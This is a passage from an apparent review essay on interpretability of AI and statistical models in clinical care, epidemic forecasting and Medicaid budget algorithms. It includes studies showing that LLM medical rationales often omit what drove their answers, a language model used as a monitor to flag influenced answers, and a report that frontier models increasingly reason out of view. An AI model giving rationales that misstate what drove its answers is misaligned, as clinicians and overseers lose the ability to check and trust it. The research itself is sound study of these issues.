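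That figure is hard to interpret, because a fact can be one of the reasons for a conclusion that would stand without it. A good doctor might diagnose pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray, and would make the same diagnosis without the fever. Overlapping clues like these may also explain why deletions changed correct answers less often than wrong ones (21% compared with 40%), which the paper presents as a paradox. In the newborn case, the researchers counted three of the five cited concepts as having affected the answer, but two of those three were DiGeorge syndrome itself and a hormone deficiency that it causes. Both are conclusions rather than facts about the baby, so it is unclear what there was to delete.

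Bolla and colleagues also reworded each question without altering its medical content. For three of the six models, rewording changed the answer at least as often as deleting a cited concept did. One of them, OpenBioLLM, changed its answer after 51% of rewordings and 28% of deletions. Part of the 23.3% may therefore reflect unstable answers rather than reasons that affected the answer.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details in questions and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the changes. When they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness", Llama 3.1 still discussed the acute illness and recommended the same drug. Across 11 open models, 72.9% of such edits neither appeared in the reasoning nor changed the answer. But two doctors reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer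 still defensible in 98.5% of them. Written reasoning can also leave out a detail because it doesn't matter.

Their other experiments are better evidence that the reasoning often has little effect. The researchers cut the reasoning short or altered a decisive word, then let the model continue. Accuracy hardly changed, and it didn't fall when the models answered without written reasoning, so they apparently didn't need it for these questions. But most of the models were small or old, and exam questions are easier than many real cases. When a problem is too hard to solve without written steps, the model depends more on those steps, so they should reveal more about how it reaches its answer. This may change, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

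### Reading the full reasoning, or the network itself

A clinician usually sees only the final answer and a short explanation, because the leading companies withhold their models' full reasoning. Linzmayer and Elhadad could read the full reasoning of the two open models in their study. It mentioned the misleading sentence in 81% to 98% of cases, far more often than the visible answers did.

They then asked another language model, which saw neither the misleading sentence nor the correct answer, to find answers influenced by something other than the clinical evidence. When it read gpt-oss-120b's full reasoning, it caught 46% of the affected answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaffected ones. With a description of typical warning signs it caught 78%, but the researchers had written that description after studying the same data, so it may work less well on new cases. The model never caught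 more than 32% from the visible answers alone. A hospital that buys a system without access to the full reasoning therefore loses a useful, though incomplete, way to check the system's answers.

A more direct approach is to study the network's internal activity instead of its text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to a case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain. They found internal activity that corresponded to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, before the model had written the word. When they suppressed this activity, the model suggested asking about a different symptom. This is evidence about what caused the answer, which a written rationale can't provide. But the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also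 replaces parts of the network with a simpler stand-in, which must itself be checked for faithfulness to the original. The method is still far from giving clinicians a dependable result within seconds for every patient, as they would need.

### Checking the source instead

A clinician can avoid much of this difficulty by checking the evidence for a recommendation instead of the model's account of its reasoning. If the system quotes a guideline and links to it, the clinician can check whether the quoted sentence exists, is current and applies to the patient. Links to laboratory results or original notes let the clinician check facts about the patient in the same way. If the evidence justifies the recommendation, the clinician can act on it even if the model reached it for some other reason.

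This works only if someone opens the links. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the sources cited by GPT-4o with web search failed to support about 30% of its individual statements. Software can confirm that a quotation is real by searching for the exact words. It is harder to check whether the quoted words support the conclusion, and in the radiology experiment described earlier, faulty reasoning did not make doctors less likely to accept a correct diagnosis.

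A model may also quote the question accurately without using the quoted words to reach its answer. Afolabi and colleagues required models to support each reasoning step with exact words from the question. When the researchers blanked out those words, the answer changed only about 10% of the time. Blanking them out corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong, but each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

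Source links are least helpful for finding what the system left out. A system might quote the guideline that favours a drug and omit the kidney test that rules it out, even though every link is correct. The linked record may also be wrong, as when a misdiagnosis is copied from note to note. Links are therefore most useful to a clinician who already knows what else to look for. They are less useful to a developer checking whether the model relies on a shortcut, because the developer has to run altered cases through the model to find out what influenced its answer.

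### The FDA's questions about generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that generate text, images or other content. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets no policy. It contains 26 questions, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). The comment period closed on October 19.

Several of the questions concern whether users can judge an output for themselves. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether tools for patients carry more risk than tools for clinicians, and whether it matters if the clinician is a generalist or a specialist. The paper relates this to the test in the agency's decision-support rules, which is whether a professional can independently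 review the basis for a recommendation. Some evidence suggests that patients need more protection. Afolabi and colleagues showed the three models' answers to real patients' questions to five physicians and ten members of the public. The physicians saw clear differences in quality, while the members of the public rated all three models about equally well.

According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA may also put measurements, signal processing and laboratory-type tests in a higher risk category, even when they only provide information, because users often can't verify the basis for the result.

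A device company that builds on another company's language model may know little about how that model works. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes a possible remedy, in which the developer would voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file on the model's design, training data, known failures and results for different groups of patients. Only the FDA would see the file, not clinicians.

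The FDA is considering approval tests modelled on how doctors qualify, with exam-like benchmarks followed by checks in clinical settings. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, lists ten proposed areas for the benchmarks. They include false confidence, automation bias, and whether answers stay the same when someone rewords a question or reorders its contents. The faithfulness of a rationale is not among them. But the rewording tests would already cover part of it, because they show whether an irrelevant change alters the answer. A manufacturer would only have to check as well whether the rationale mentioned the change.

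Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised a device of this kind. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it had not, while Innolitics points to an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The disagreement may be about definitions, since Innolitics describes the product as a language model that handles the conversation around a fixed protocol. With that design, the reasons for a decision are in the protocol, which a clinician can follow if the company discloses it. The language model contributes only what it took from the conversation, which staff can compare with the patient's own words.

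## Models used by public-health agencies

A clinician can check a model's advice by examining the patient, but a health department that acts on a forecast may wait weeks to learn whether it was right, and by then the decision has affected a whole population. Officials must also defend the decision in public. *Use of Modeling to Inform Decision Making in North Carolina* (Johnson, Biddell and colleagues, 2022) analysed interviews about COVID-19 models with 19 decision makers, including a sheriff, school leaders and local health directors. Most were wary of making a decision that would draw criticism to their county or organisation if the model proved wrong.

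Agencies also have less data than the size of their populations suggests. The winter of 2024–25 was only the third full season in which American teams forecast influenza hospital admissions, according to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*. Three winters in fifty states make 150 epidemics, but they are not independent examples, because the same viruses reach most states within weeks of each other.

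### Mechanistic and statistical models

A mechanistic epidemic model represents how an infection passes from person to person. The best-known one divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infectious, and R who have recovered and are immune:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Each line gives the rate at which one group grows or shrinks. β is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if nobody were immune, and γ is the share of infectious people who recover each day.

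Suppose a city of one million has 990,000 susceptible and 10,000 infectious people, with β at 0.3 and γ at 0.1. Over the next day there are 0.3 × 990,000 × 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 2,970 new infections and 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 recoveries. The city then has 987,030 susceptible, 11,970 infectious and 1,000 recovered people. If closing schools and offices halved β, there would be 1,485 new infections, and the number of infectious people would still rise, to 10,485. To make it fall at once, the city would have to cut β by about two-thirds.

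Officials can question every assumption in this calculation and change most of them. They can ask how long people are infectious (a γ of 0.1 means ten days on average), how many are already immune, and whether immunity lasts. They can also ask whether everyone mixes evenly, which would make a schoolchild and a retired person living alone equally likely to meet an infectious person. More complex versions split the population by age or add a delay before people become infectious.

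A model's assumptions can be visible and still be wrong. With β at 0.4 and γ at 0.2, the same city would have 11,960 infectious people the next day, almost the same as before, so it would be hard to tell from early case counts which version was right. But if nobody changed their behaviour, the first version would eventually infect more than nine people in ten and the second about four in five. *Spatio-temporal machine learning for multi-horizon prediction of bluetongue outbreaks*, which concerns a livestock disease, describes the same trade-off in mechanistic models, which have a clear biological meaning and can answer "what if" questions but can be less accurate because of uncertain parameters and strong assumptions.

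A statistical model extends patterns in past counts without representing infection. One that Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, describes in its *season summary 2025 presentation* is roughly a weighted sum of hospital admissions and emergency-department data from one and two weeks earlier. Anyone could compute its forecast on a calculator, so it is interpretable too. It needs no assumption about immunity, but it can't estimate the effect of closing schools because it has no term for that. Mechanistic models, which do represent infection, are not always interpretable. A simulation that follows millions of imaginary people through their daily contacts may be impossible for anyone to trace.

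The "what if" question also affects how agencies can test a model. If the city's model predicts 2,970 infections and officials respond by halving contacts, 1,485 people are infected. The prediction then looks twice as high as it should have been, although it was right about what would have happened without that response. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* therefore calls such results projections, which are not expected to come true as they stand, rather than forecasts. Comparing a projection with the outcome cannot distinguish a useful warning from a bad model, so officials also have to judge the model's assumptions. The case for testing a model rather than tracing how it reaches its results is therefore weaker here than for a sepsis alert.

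### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Google Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate current influenza activity from internet searches. Its researchers compared 50 million search terms with official records of visits to doctors and kept 45 terms. They removed by hand some terms that matched the records but were unrelated to flu, such as searches about high-school basketball, which is also played in winter.

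*A stacked ensemble model with NNLS-based weighting for influenza forecasting* reports that Google Flu Trends had some early predictive ability, but that its accuracy was limited, it didn't properly account for noise and outside influences, and Google discontinued it. In early 2013, its estimate of doctors' visits for flu-like illness was more than double the official figure (Lazer and colleagues, *The Parable of Google Flu*, 2014).

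The original formula had a single input, the share of all searches that used the chosen terms, although people often cite the project as a warning about complex algorithms. Like the five-item score described earlier, it was a black box because of secrecy. Google never published the full list of terms, so outsiders couldn't check whether other terms resembled the basketball searches.

### The forecast hubs

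Since 2013 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has invited outside teams to forecast influenza each season through its FluSight project. In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts launched a similar COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Each week, teams submit a middle estimate and intervals for every state, and the hub combines them into an ensemble. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) describes two versions of the COVID-19 ensemble, an unweighted median of all eligible forecasts and a weighted median that favours teams with good recent scores.

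Evaluators use the weighted interval score, in which lower is better. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 0.025 times the interval's width, plus how far the outcome falls outside it. An interval of 800 to 1,200 deaths gets a penalty of 10 if the true number lies inside and 110 if it is 1,300. The full score averages such penalties over several intervals and includes the error of the middle estimate, so both vague and overconfident forecasts score badly.

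Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 28 models of COVID-19 deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. The error of the ensemble, which combined forecasts from multiple models, was 39% lower than that of a baseline that predicted each week's deaths would equal the previous week's. Nine of the other models did no better than the baseline. The best single model's error was 37% lower than the baseline's, but nobody could have known in spring 2020 which model that would be. The ensemble ranked first less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than three-quarters of the time.

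Forecasting was least accurate when officials most needed it. In the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, the models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Both mechanistic and statistical models were among the best performers, so the results give agencies no general reason to avoid models with visible assumptions.

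Influenza forecasts show much the same pattern. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) found that no type of model was consistently best over ten seasons, while the FluSight ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* ranks the ensemble second in the first season and fifth in the second. The CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* reports that it beat 27 of 28 models in 2023–24 but missed the rapid rise in November and the fall in January. For 2024–25, Delphi's *season summary 2025* gives the best single model an average score of 128.6 and the ensemble 140.8.

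Giving more weight to teams that have recently done well seems an obvious improvement. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, tried six ways of doing so. The table shows two of them for national influenza admissions, with the error of the plain median set to 1:

| Forecast | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
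| Plain median | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Median weighted by the last six weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Mean weighted by the last two weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Baseline (no change) | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.78 |

The method that reduced the error by 20% in the last season had more than doubled it two years earlier. Frutos and colleagues suggest keeping the plain median until one of the alternatives is more consistent. The median is the safest choice on current evidence and the simplest rule to explain to the public.

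### Forecasting programs written by AI

In September 2025, Google researchers Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues described a system that writes forecasting programs (*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*). They gave a language model the forecasting task and a way to score the results. The language model writes a program, a computer runs it on past data and scores it, and the language model rewrites it to improve the score. A search procedure selects which versions to develop further, dividing effort between the best so far and less explored ideas. For each forecast of COVID-19 admissions in 2024–25, the system chose a program based on its score over the previous six weeks.

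The resulting forecasts scored 26 on average, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble. However, Google's researchers made them after the season had ended. Hospitals often correct their counts weeks later. The programs used the corrected figures, while the hub's teams had only the first reports. If a state first reports 100 admissions and later revises this to 150, a program that starts from 150 has a large advantage.

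In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) measured how much data revisions affected the comparison between Google's forecasts and the ensemble. The two were equally good where the latest count later changed by 1% or less, but Google's error was 31% lower where the count changed by more than 25%. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20% of the total difference. Bracher and Funk conclude that leaked information produced essentially all of the improvement, though they still find it impressive that Google's programs matched the ensemble. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar problem, as it looked accurate partly because its inputs included doctors' actions.

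A revised system then competed in real time, which removed this advantage. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of the system's programs consistently matched or beat the CDC ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) in 2025–26. According to Bracher and Funk, the system's ensemble ranked first for all three diseases.

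Martinson and colleagues call the programs "transparent". An epidemiologist can read and rerun a written program, but not a forecast generated directly by a language model. Readable code is a form of disclosure, but it makes a model interpretable only if someone can follow the calculation it performs. For example, nobody can trace the calculation in a model made of hundreds of decision trees, even if the program that trains it is short.

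### Whether an ensemble of readable models is interpretable

Suppose five teams, each with an interpretable model, forecast 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,300 and 4,000 admissions. The median is 1,100, and the outlying forecast of 4,000 does not distort it. The next week, the third team raises its forecast from 1,100 to 1,400 and the others keep theirs the same. The median rises to 1,300, which is the fourth team's forecast. An official could not explain this rise of 200 from either team's model alone, because the fourth team's forecast did not change and the third team's rose by 300.

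A model built by adding up many readable parts can be interpretable, as when the small trees in an explainable boosting machine add up to one curve per input. Epidemic models with different structures don't combine in this way. Of the 28 models that Cramer and colleagues studied, only seven explicitly assumed that behaviour such as social distancing would change during the forecast period. The median of such a group has no single set of assumptions for an official to inspect. It may take its middle estimate from one model and its upper limit from another.

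Many of the component models aren't readable either. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* records 110 models by May 2022 and notes that the hub placed no restrictions on the information or code behind them. Delphi's entry was an ensemble whose weights could differ from state to state, and Delphi changed its influenza version three times between November 2024 and January 2025. The hub's ensemble is therefore a black box by the whole-calculation test, even though its last step is very simple.

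This matters less to a hospital deciding how many beds to staff next week, because the ensemble's public record is a good reason to use it. Officials deciding whether to close schools have more reason to care, because they need a model that represents the closure. *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics* recommends that forecasts come with brief explanations of why they changed, such as a shift in testing. The example above suggests that such an explanation could easily be wrong when the forecast is a median.

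A scenario model with stated assumptions is easier to examine when its projections are wrong. In August 2025 the CDC projected the coming COVID-19 season under two scenarios, with and without a new variant that could partly escape immunity. The CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that the model predicted the timing of the peak to within a week but overestimated its height. The agency had expected a peak at least similar to the previous winter's 4.2 hospital admissions per 100,000 people, but the actual peak was 2.0. The CDC listed possible reasons, including immunity from a large summer wave, the absence of a new variant, milder disease and less testing. It couldn't tell how much each contributed, but it knew which assumptions to re-examine.

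### QCovid and the shielding list

Agencies also use models to choose whom to protect. Early in the pandemic, England advised people with certain medical histories, such as an organ transplant, to "shield" by staying at home. A list of diagnoses misses people who are in danger because they have several moderate risks, such as a 68-year-old with diabetes, obesity and kidney disease. England's Chief Medical Officer commissioned a formula, QCovid, to identify them.

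According to *Common protocol for validation of the QCOVID algorithm*, QCovid uses 40 inputs, including age, sex, ethnicity, neighbourhood deprivation, body mass index and 33 medical conditions and treatments. It predicts a person's chance of catching COVID-19 and being admitted to hospital within 90 days, and their chance of catching it and dying in the same period. Its developers trained it on 6.08 million people and tested it on 2.17 million. The formula resembles logistic regression, with curves for age and body mass. Clift, Coupland and colleagues (2020) published it in *Living risk prediction algorithm (QCOVID) for risk of hospital admission and mortality*. The 5% of people with the highest predicted risk accounted for about three-quarters of the deaths. Part of this ranking is easy because COVID-19 killed far more old people than young ones.

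In February 2021 the National Health Service used the formula to add about 1.7 million people to the shielding list. Because the formula was public, anyone could see that it used ethnicity and deprivation, and officials had to defend those choices openly.

The formula's target has a weakness that can't be seen in its weights. The training data ran from January to April 2020, and the government began telling the most vulnerable people to shield in late March. Transplant patients who stayed at home were less likely to catch the virus, so the records would make transplants look safer than they were. Asthma posed the same problem in the pneumonia study, where intensive care lowered the recorded risk. The bias did little harm because officials used the formula to add people to the shielding list, and those already on it for a diagnosis stayed there. If officials had used the formula to decide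 who could stop shielding, the same bias could have led to deaths.

A later version, QCOVID4, avoids much of the difficulty by predicting risk after a positive test. Hippisley-Cox, Khunti and colleagues (2023), in *Risk prediction of covid-19 related death or hospital admission*, trained it only on people who had tested positive during the omicron wave, so avoiding infection no longer makes a person appear low risk. *External validation of the QCovid 2 and 3 risk prediction algorithms* (Kerr, Millington and colleagues, 2023) tested intermediate versions in Scotland, and *An external validation of the QCOVID3 risk prediction algorithm* (Lyons, Nafilyan and colleagues, 2023) tested one in Wales. Neither test was fully independent, since Julia Hippisley-Cox, one of QCovid's developers, co-wrote both papers.

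### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, a university hospital system in California, used a much simpler formula to decide which staff would get the first COVID-19 vaccines. The formula assigned only seven of the first 5,000 doses to residents, the doctors in training who treat many patients, according to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020). Stanford had about 1,300 residents and fellows, according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020). The formula placed some senior doctors who had less contact with patients ahead of them.

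Stanford's formula for prioritizing COVID-19 vaccinations added points for age, job and state guidelines, up to 3.48, according to *Incident 91*, an entry in a database of AI failures. Resident doctors move between units and had no fixed location in the records. They said they therefore got zero points for location, and fewer points for age because they were young, according to Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020).

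An example with invented points shows the fault. Suppose staff get 0.01 points per year of age and up to one point for the infection risk where they work. A 64-year-old manager in a quiet office gets 0.64 + 0.10 = 0.74. A 29-year-old resident on a COVID-19 ward should get 0.29 + 0.90 = 1.19, but gets only 0.29 if no location is on file. The formula treated "unknown" as "no risk", much as the pneumonia database had stored missing heart rates as zero.

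The age points were questionable even for staff with a location. The epidemiologist Whitney Robinson, quoted in Government Technology, objected to prioritizing by age within a group chosen for its exposure to the virus. In her example, this puts executives working from home ahead of young doctors in the emergency department.

Each rule looks sensible on its own, since older people are more likely to die of COVID-19 and some wards are more dangerous than others. A reviewer who read only the formula could easily have approved it. Sorting the finished list by job and counting the residents would have exposed the error in minutes. The same check would have worked equally well on a black-box model.

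Publishing the rules beforehand might also have prevented it. Residents knew that they had no fixed unit, so one of them would probably have noticed the problem. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* cites a resident who complained that her colleagues didn't know how the hospital was setting priorities and had no part in the decision. Once residents saw the result, they could identify the cause quickly because the formula was so short. But the hospital's vaccine task force allegedly left the list unchanged when they first complained, and Stanford dropped the formula only after a public protest.

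### What the WHO and health officials ask for

The World Health Organization (WHO) published its main guidance on AI in health in 2021, after 18 months of expert discussion. Cátedra UNESCO de Bioética's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* explains that the guidance applies to disease surveillance and outbreak response as well as patient care. One of its six principles is to ensure "transparency, explainability and intelligibility", which the United Nations agency for telecommunications also endorses (ITU, 2022). For the WHO, transparency means that developers should publish enough information to allow public debate before anyone uses a system. Explainability means giving reasons in a form that suits the person receiving them.

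The guidance states that full explainability may sometimes reduce accuracy, and it calls for rigorous tests in the settings where people will use a system. It therefore doesn't require interpretable models. A health department could follow it with a well-documented ensemble, while Stanford's formula, though readable, would have failed the disclosure requirement. In 2024, the WHO added guidance on large multimodal models, which handle text, images and other data. The UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* lists the advice to governments, including the use of laws and regulations to hold such systems to ethical standards whatever their level of risk.

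Officials who use epidemic models tend to have more practical concerns. *Assessing Public Health Capacity for Infectious Disease Modeling* (Crouch, Allen and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 23 people from nine state and local health departments in Montana, Utah and Washington. Some distrusted models because the models were unfamiliar or because their COVID-19 predictions had been inaccurate or inconsistent. Rural officials said their own case counts were too small for reliable predictions, while models that pooled several counties no longer described theirs, and explaining the models better would not solve this.

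Two of the participants' requests favour models that people can follow and change. One state official complained that tools which "don't allow you enough access into them" can reduce a department's capacity. Participants also wanted scenarios to include only measures they could take. For example, a county that cannot require masks has no use for a scenario in which everyone wears one. A department that has a mechanistic model's equations can remove that assumption, which it cannot do with a finished forecast.

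Showing officials a model's assumptions doesn't always increase their trust in it. In India, policy makers working to eliminate visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, felt that assumptions and uncertainty made the results speculative, according to *Challenges of using modelling evidence in the visceral leishmaniasis elimination programme*. That may be a reasonable response to weak assumptions. *The role of modelling and analytics in South African COVID-19 planning* reports that health planners there, by contrast, often ignored the uncertainty ranges and ordered the exact quantities given by the middle estimate.

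Many officials will never read a model's equations. Several of the officials Johnson and colleagues interviewed relied on a trained colleague to interpret models, and a few used only models that their local health director had approved. An interpretable model can still help them if the colleague or director has the time and skill to work through it. In some of the rural counties that Crouch and colleagues describe, the whole health department may be one part-time nurse.

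## The accountability argument from reasons, appeals and liability

Officials and doctors who act on a model's output may later have to answer for the result. One argument for interpretable models is that people cannot properly do this if nobody can follow the model's calculation. This argument combines several demands. If Medicare refuses to pay for a spinal steroid injection after a company's software has screened the request, the patient may want a reason for the refusal and a real chance to show that it was wrong, which is called contestability. If it was wrong, the patient may also want to know who was responsible for preventing the mistake. If the delay in treatment caused lasting harm, legal liability determines who must pay compensation.

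### What each demand requires

According to the argument about reasons, an agency that can't follow its model can't give an honest reason for a decision, because an honest reason must be the one that produced the decision. This is convincing when the model's output has no other justification. If a formula sets a disabled person's care budget at $30,000, only the calculation explains why the figure isn't $35,000. The injection is different because Medicare has published criteria for what it covers. Suppose the criteria require six weeks of other treatment first, and the reason given for denying coverage is that the patient has had only four. That reason is right or wrong regardless of what the software computed, so a reason tied to the individual case is enough.

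An appeal needs more information. The mistake could be in the facts about the patient, in the weight given to one of those facts, or in the rule that turns a score into a decision, and only someone who can follow the whole calculation can check all three. Disclosing the inputs is enough to find a wrong fact, and the agency can then correct it and rerun the model, even if the model is a black box. A bad weight is harder to find without seeing inside the model. An audit of thousands of decisions may reveal it, but one patient can't run such an audit, and its average results may not settle that patient's case.

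Responsibility depends less on the formula than on who made the decisions about the model. Hatherley and colleagues report the worry that opaque systems make it hard to decide who is to blame when a patient is harmed, since the developer, the hospital and the doctor can each blame the others. But a readable formula doesn't show who chose its target, checked its data or approved its use. When hospitals selected patients for extra care with an algorithm that predicted cost instead of need, the fault was the choice of target. A record of who made that choice, and who knew how hospitals would use the score, would help establish responsibility more than the algorithm's weights would.

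A patient who sues usually has to prove that someone fell below the expected standard and that this caused the harm. With an interpretable model, anyone can recalculate the output without the alleged error. An expert can do the same by rerunning a black box, but only if the hospital has kept the exact version and the original inputs, and a court grants access. Hospitals that retrain their models, as users of Epic's second sepsis model can, would need to keep every version.

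### Idaho's trade-secret formula

Medicaid is the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. In Idaho it paid for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. Each year an assessor filled in a six-page form about the person's needs, and software used the answers to set a limit on the budget for their care. In July 2011 the state changed the formula, and many budgets fell. The notices sent to participants gave only the new amount, according to Midpage (2015), a legal database. Participants sued in K.W. v. Armstrong, complaining of cuts as large as 42%, Courthouse News reports. The state said the formula was a trade secret and refused to reveal it until the lawsuit forced it to, according to the ACLU of Idaho, a civil-liberties group that fought the case.

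The formula turned out to be simple. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives part of one plaintiff's calculation. The software started with a constant, subtracted an amount for her age and added one for her living situation:

$24,476.75 − $3,190.68 + $8,881.87 = $30,167.94

The state then added amounts for other needs, such as help with eating or using the toilet, to reach the final budget. This is much like a scoring system with dollars in place of points. Anyone with the list of amounts could follow the calculation, so it was a black box only because the state kept it secret.

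Once the state had revealed the formula, the plaintiffs' lawyers and expert could ask where the dollar amounts came from. The state had started with 3,512 participants' records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Another 643 had a Medicaid number that matched nothing in the state's systems, and one record showed a budget of $24 million. The software used 733 records, 21% of the original number. The court said 66% went unused, apparently not counting the first 1,300. The data also contained too few people from one region.

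State officials estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants (360 to 540 people) too little, but they had never checked. They knew the formula needed recalibrating every year and hadn't done it. Before the state abolished staff reviews, reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. That share is very high, although it isn't the error rate for all participants, because people with good grounds for complaint were presumably more likely to get a review.

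Someone reading the formula would not have seen these faults. A deduction of $3,190.68 for age looks exact, but the state had used only a fifth of its records. The lawyers found the faults by questioning officials under oath and having an expert analyse the data. The court ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, which violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. Such cases depend on due process in the United States because the country has no general right to an explanation like the one in European law. The judge told the state to improve the tool and test it regularly.

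### Appeals without the evidence

Publishing the formula did not make Idaho's decisions contestable. The formula's inputs included scores from a 20-page booklet about what the person could do, such as copying a circle or asking for food. Assessors added the points and copied them by hand onto worksheets, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at their answers but not copy them, and the state barred the booklet from appeal hearings. The booklet's publisher held the copyright and feared that it would lose sales and that people would learn which answers to give.

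The court found that nobody could prove a scoring error without the document that contained it. It suggested protecting the publisher by limiting access to the scoring pages and forbidding wider use. The same problem arose when Idaho considered a different assessment whose publisher kept the manual from Medicaid recipients. In 2023 a federal judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout an appeal "defies logic", as ACLU of Idaho (2023) reports. Trade secrecy and copyright can therefore defeat an appeal even when the arithmetic is public and simple.

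Participants also faced obstacles unrelated to the model. Hearing officers had no power to change a budget. Managers could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which no rule defined, and they gave no reasons when they refused. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and the state paid nobody specifically to help them appeal. The court required written standards, reasons for refusals and a competent helper for every participant before a cut took effect.

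Even a copy of the calculation may not explain a budget cut. If a budget falls by $4,000, the participant needs last year's calculation as well as this year's to tell whether the state changed the formula or the assessor recorded fewer needs. The judges repeatedly rejected the state's notices because the notices did not explain why budgets had fallen. The parties settled in 2016, but the ACLU of Idaho reports that the state has still not introduced a fair new system, and in 2024 the court appointed an outside official to speed up the work.

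### Arkansas's home-care algorithm

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgment to decide how many hours of home care disabled and elderly people on Medicaid should get. The algorithm sorted people into groups by diagnosis and their answers to questions about their needs, and most got fewer than 40 hours a week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The programme served about 8,000 people. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports that Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, had been using the programme to pay his parents for 56 hours a week. He and other plaintiffs said the change cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

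The algorithm was a set of fixed rules, closer to a decision tree than to a neural network, but the people affected didn't know them. Lecher's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018), in The Verge, reports two errors that emerged during the litigation. The software company had installed a version that ignored problems with diabetes, and it had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which mostly lowered people's hours. A reader of the designers' rules would have found neither error, because the installed software didn't match them. But since the rules were fixed, an expert could work out the right number of hours by hand and compare it with the software's answer. This is an advantage of rules that people can follow, because a model learned from data offers no such independent answer.

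The courts did not require an interpretable model. In May 2018 a judge barred the algorithm because the state's public notice hadn't described the nature and significance of the change, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services. The state then adopted an emergency rule to keep using it, and the state's supreme court allowed this by five votes to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports. The plaintiffs also couldn't count on getting the old system back. A federal official told Arkansas that it could not let nurses use discretion in allocating hours, the newspaper reports.

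The system that replaced the algorithm in 2019 was simpler but in one respect harsher. *Medicaid Home-Based Care: 2019–2023*, an account by the advocates who had fought the first algorithm, reports that the new system classified 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care, and that many of them lost care before they could appeal. Three people who went without care for several months during their appeals received $120,000 each in a settlement (Legal Aid of Arkansas, 2023). Continuing their care until their appeals were decided would have protected them, however complex the model was.

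### WISeR and payment for refusals

Idaho and Arkansas used software to set amounts of care. In WISeR, Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation, companies use software to screen requests for 13 services in six states. Doctors can ask for approval in advance or have the claim reviewed after treatment but before payment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records, says little is known about how the companies' AI works.

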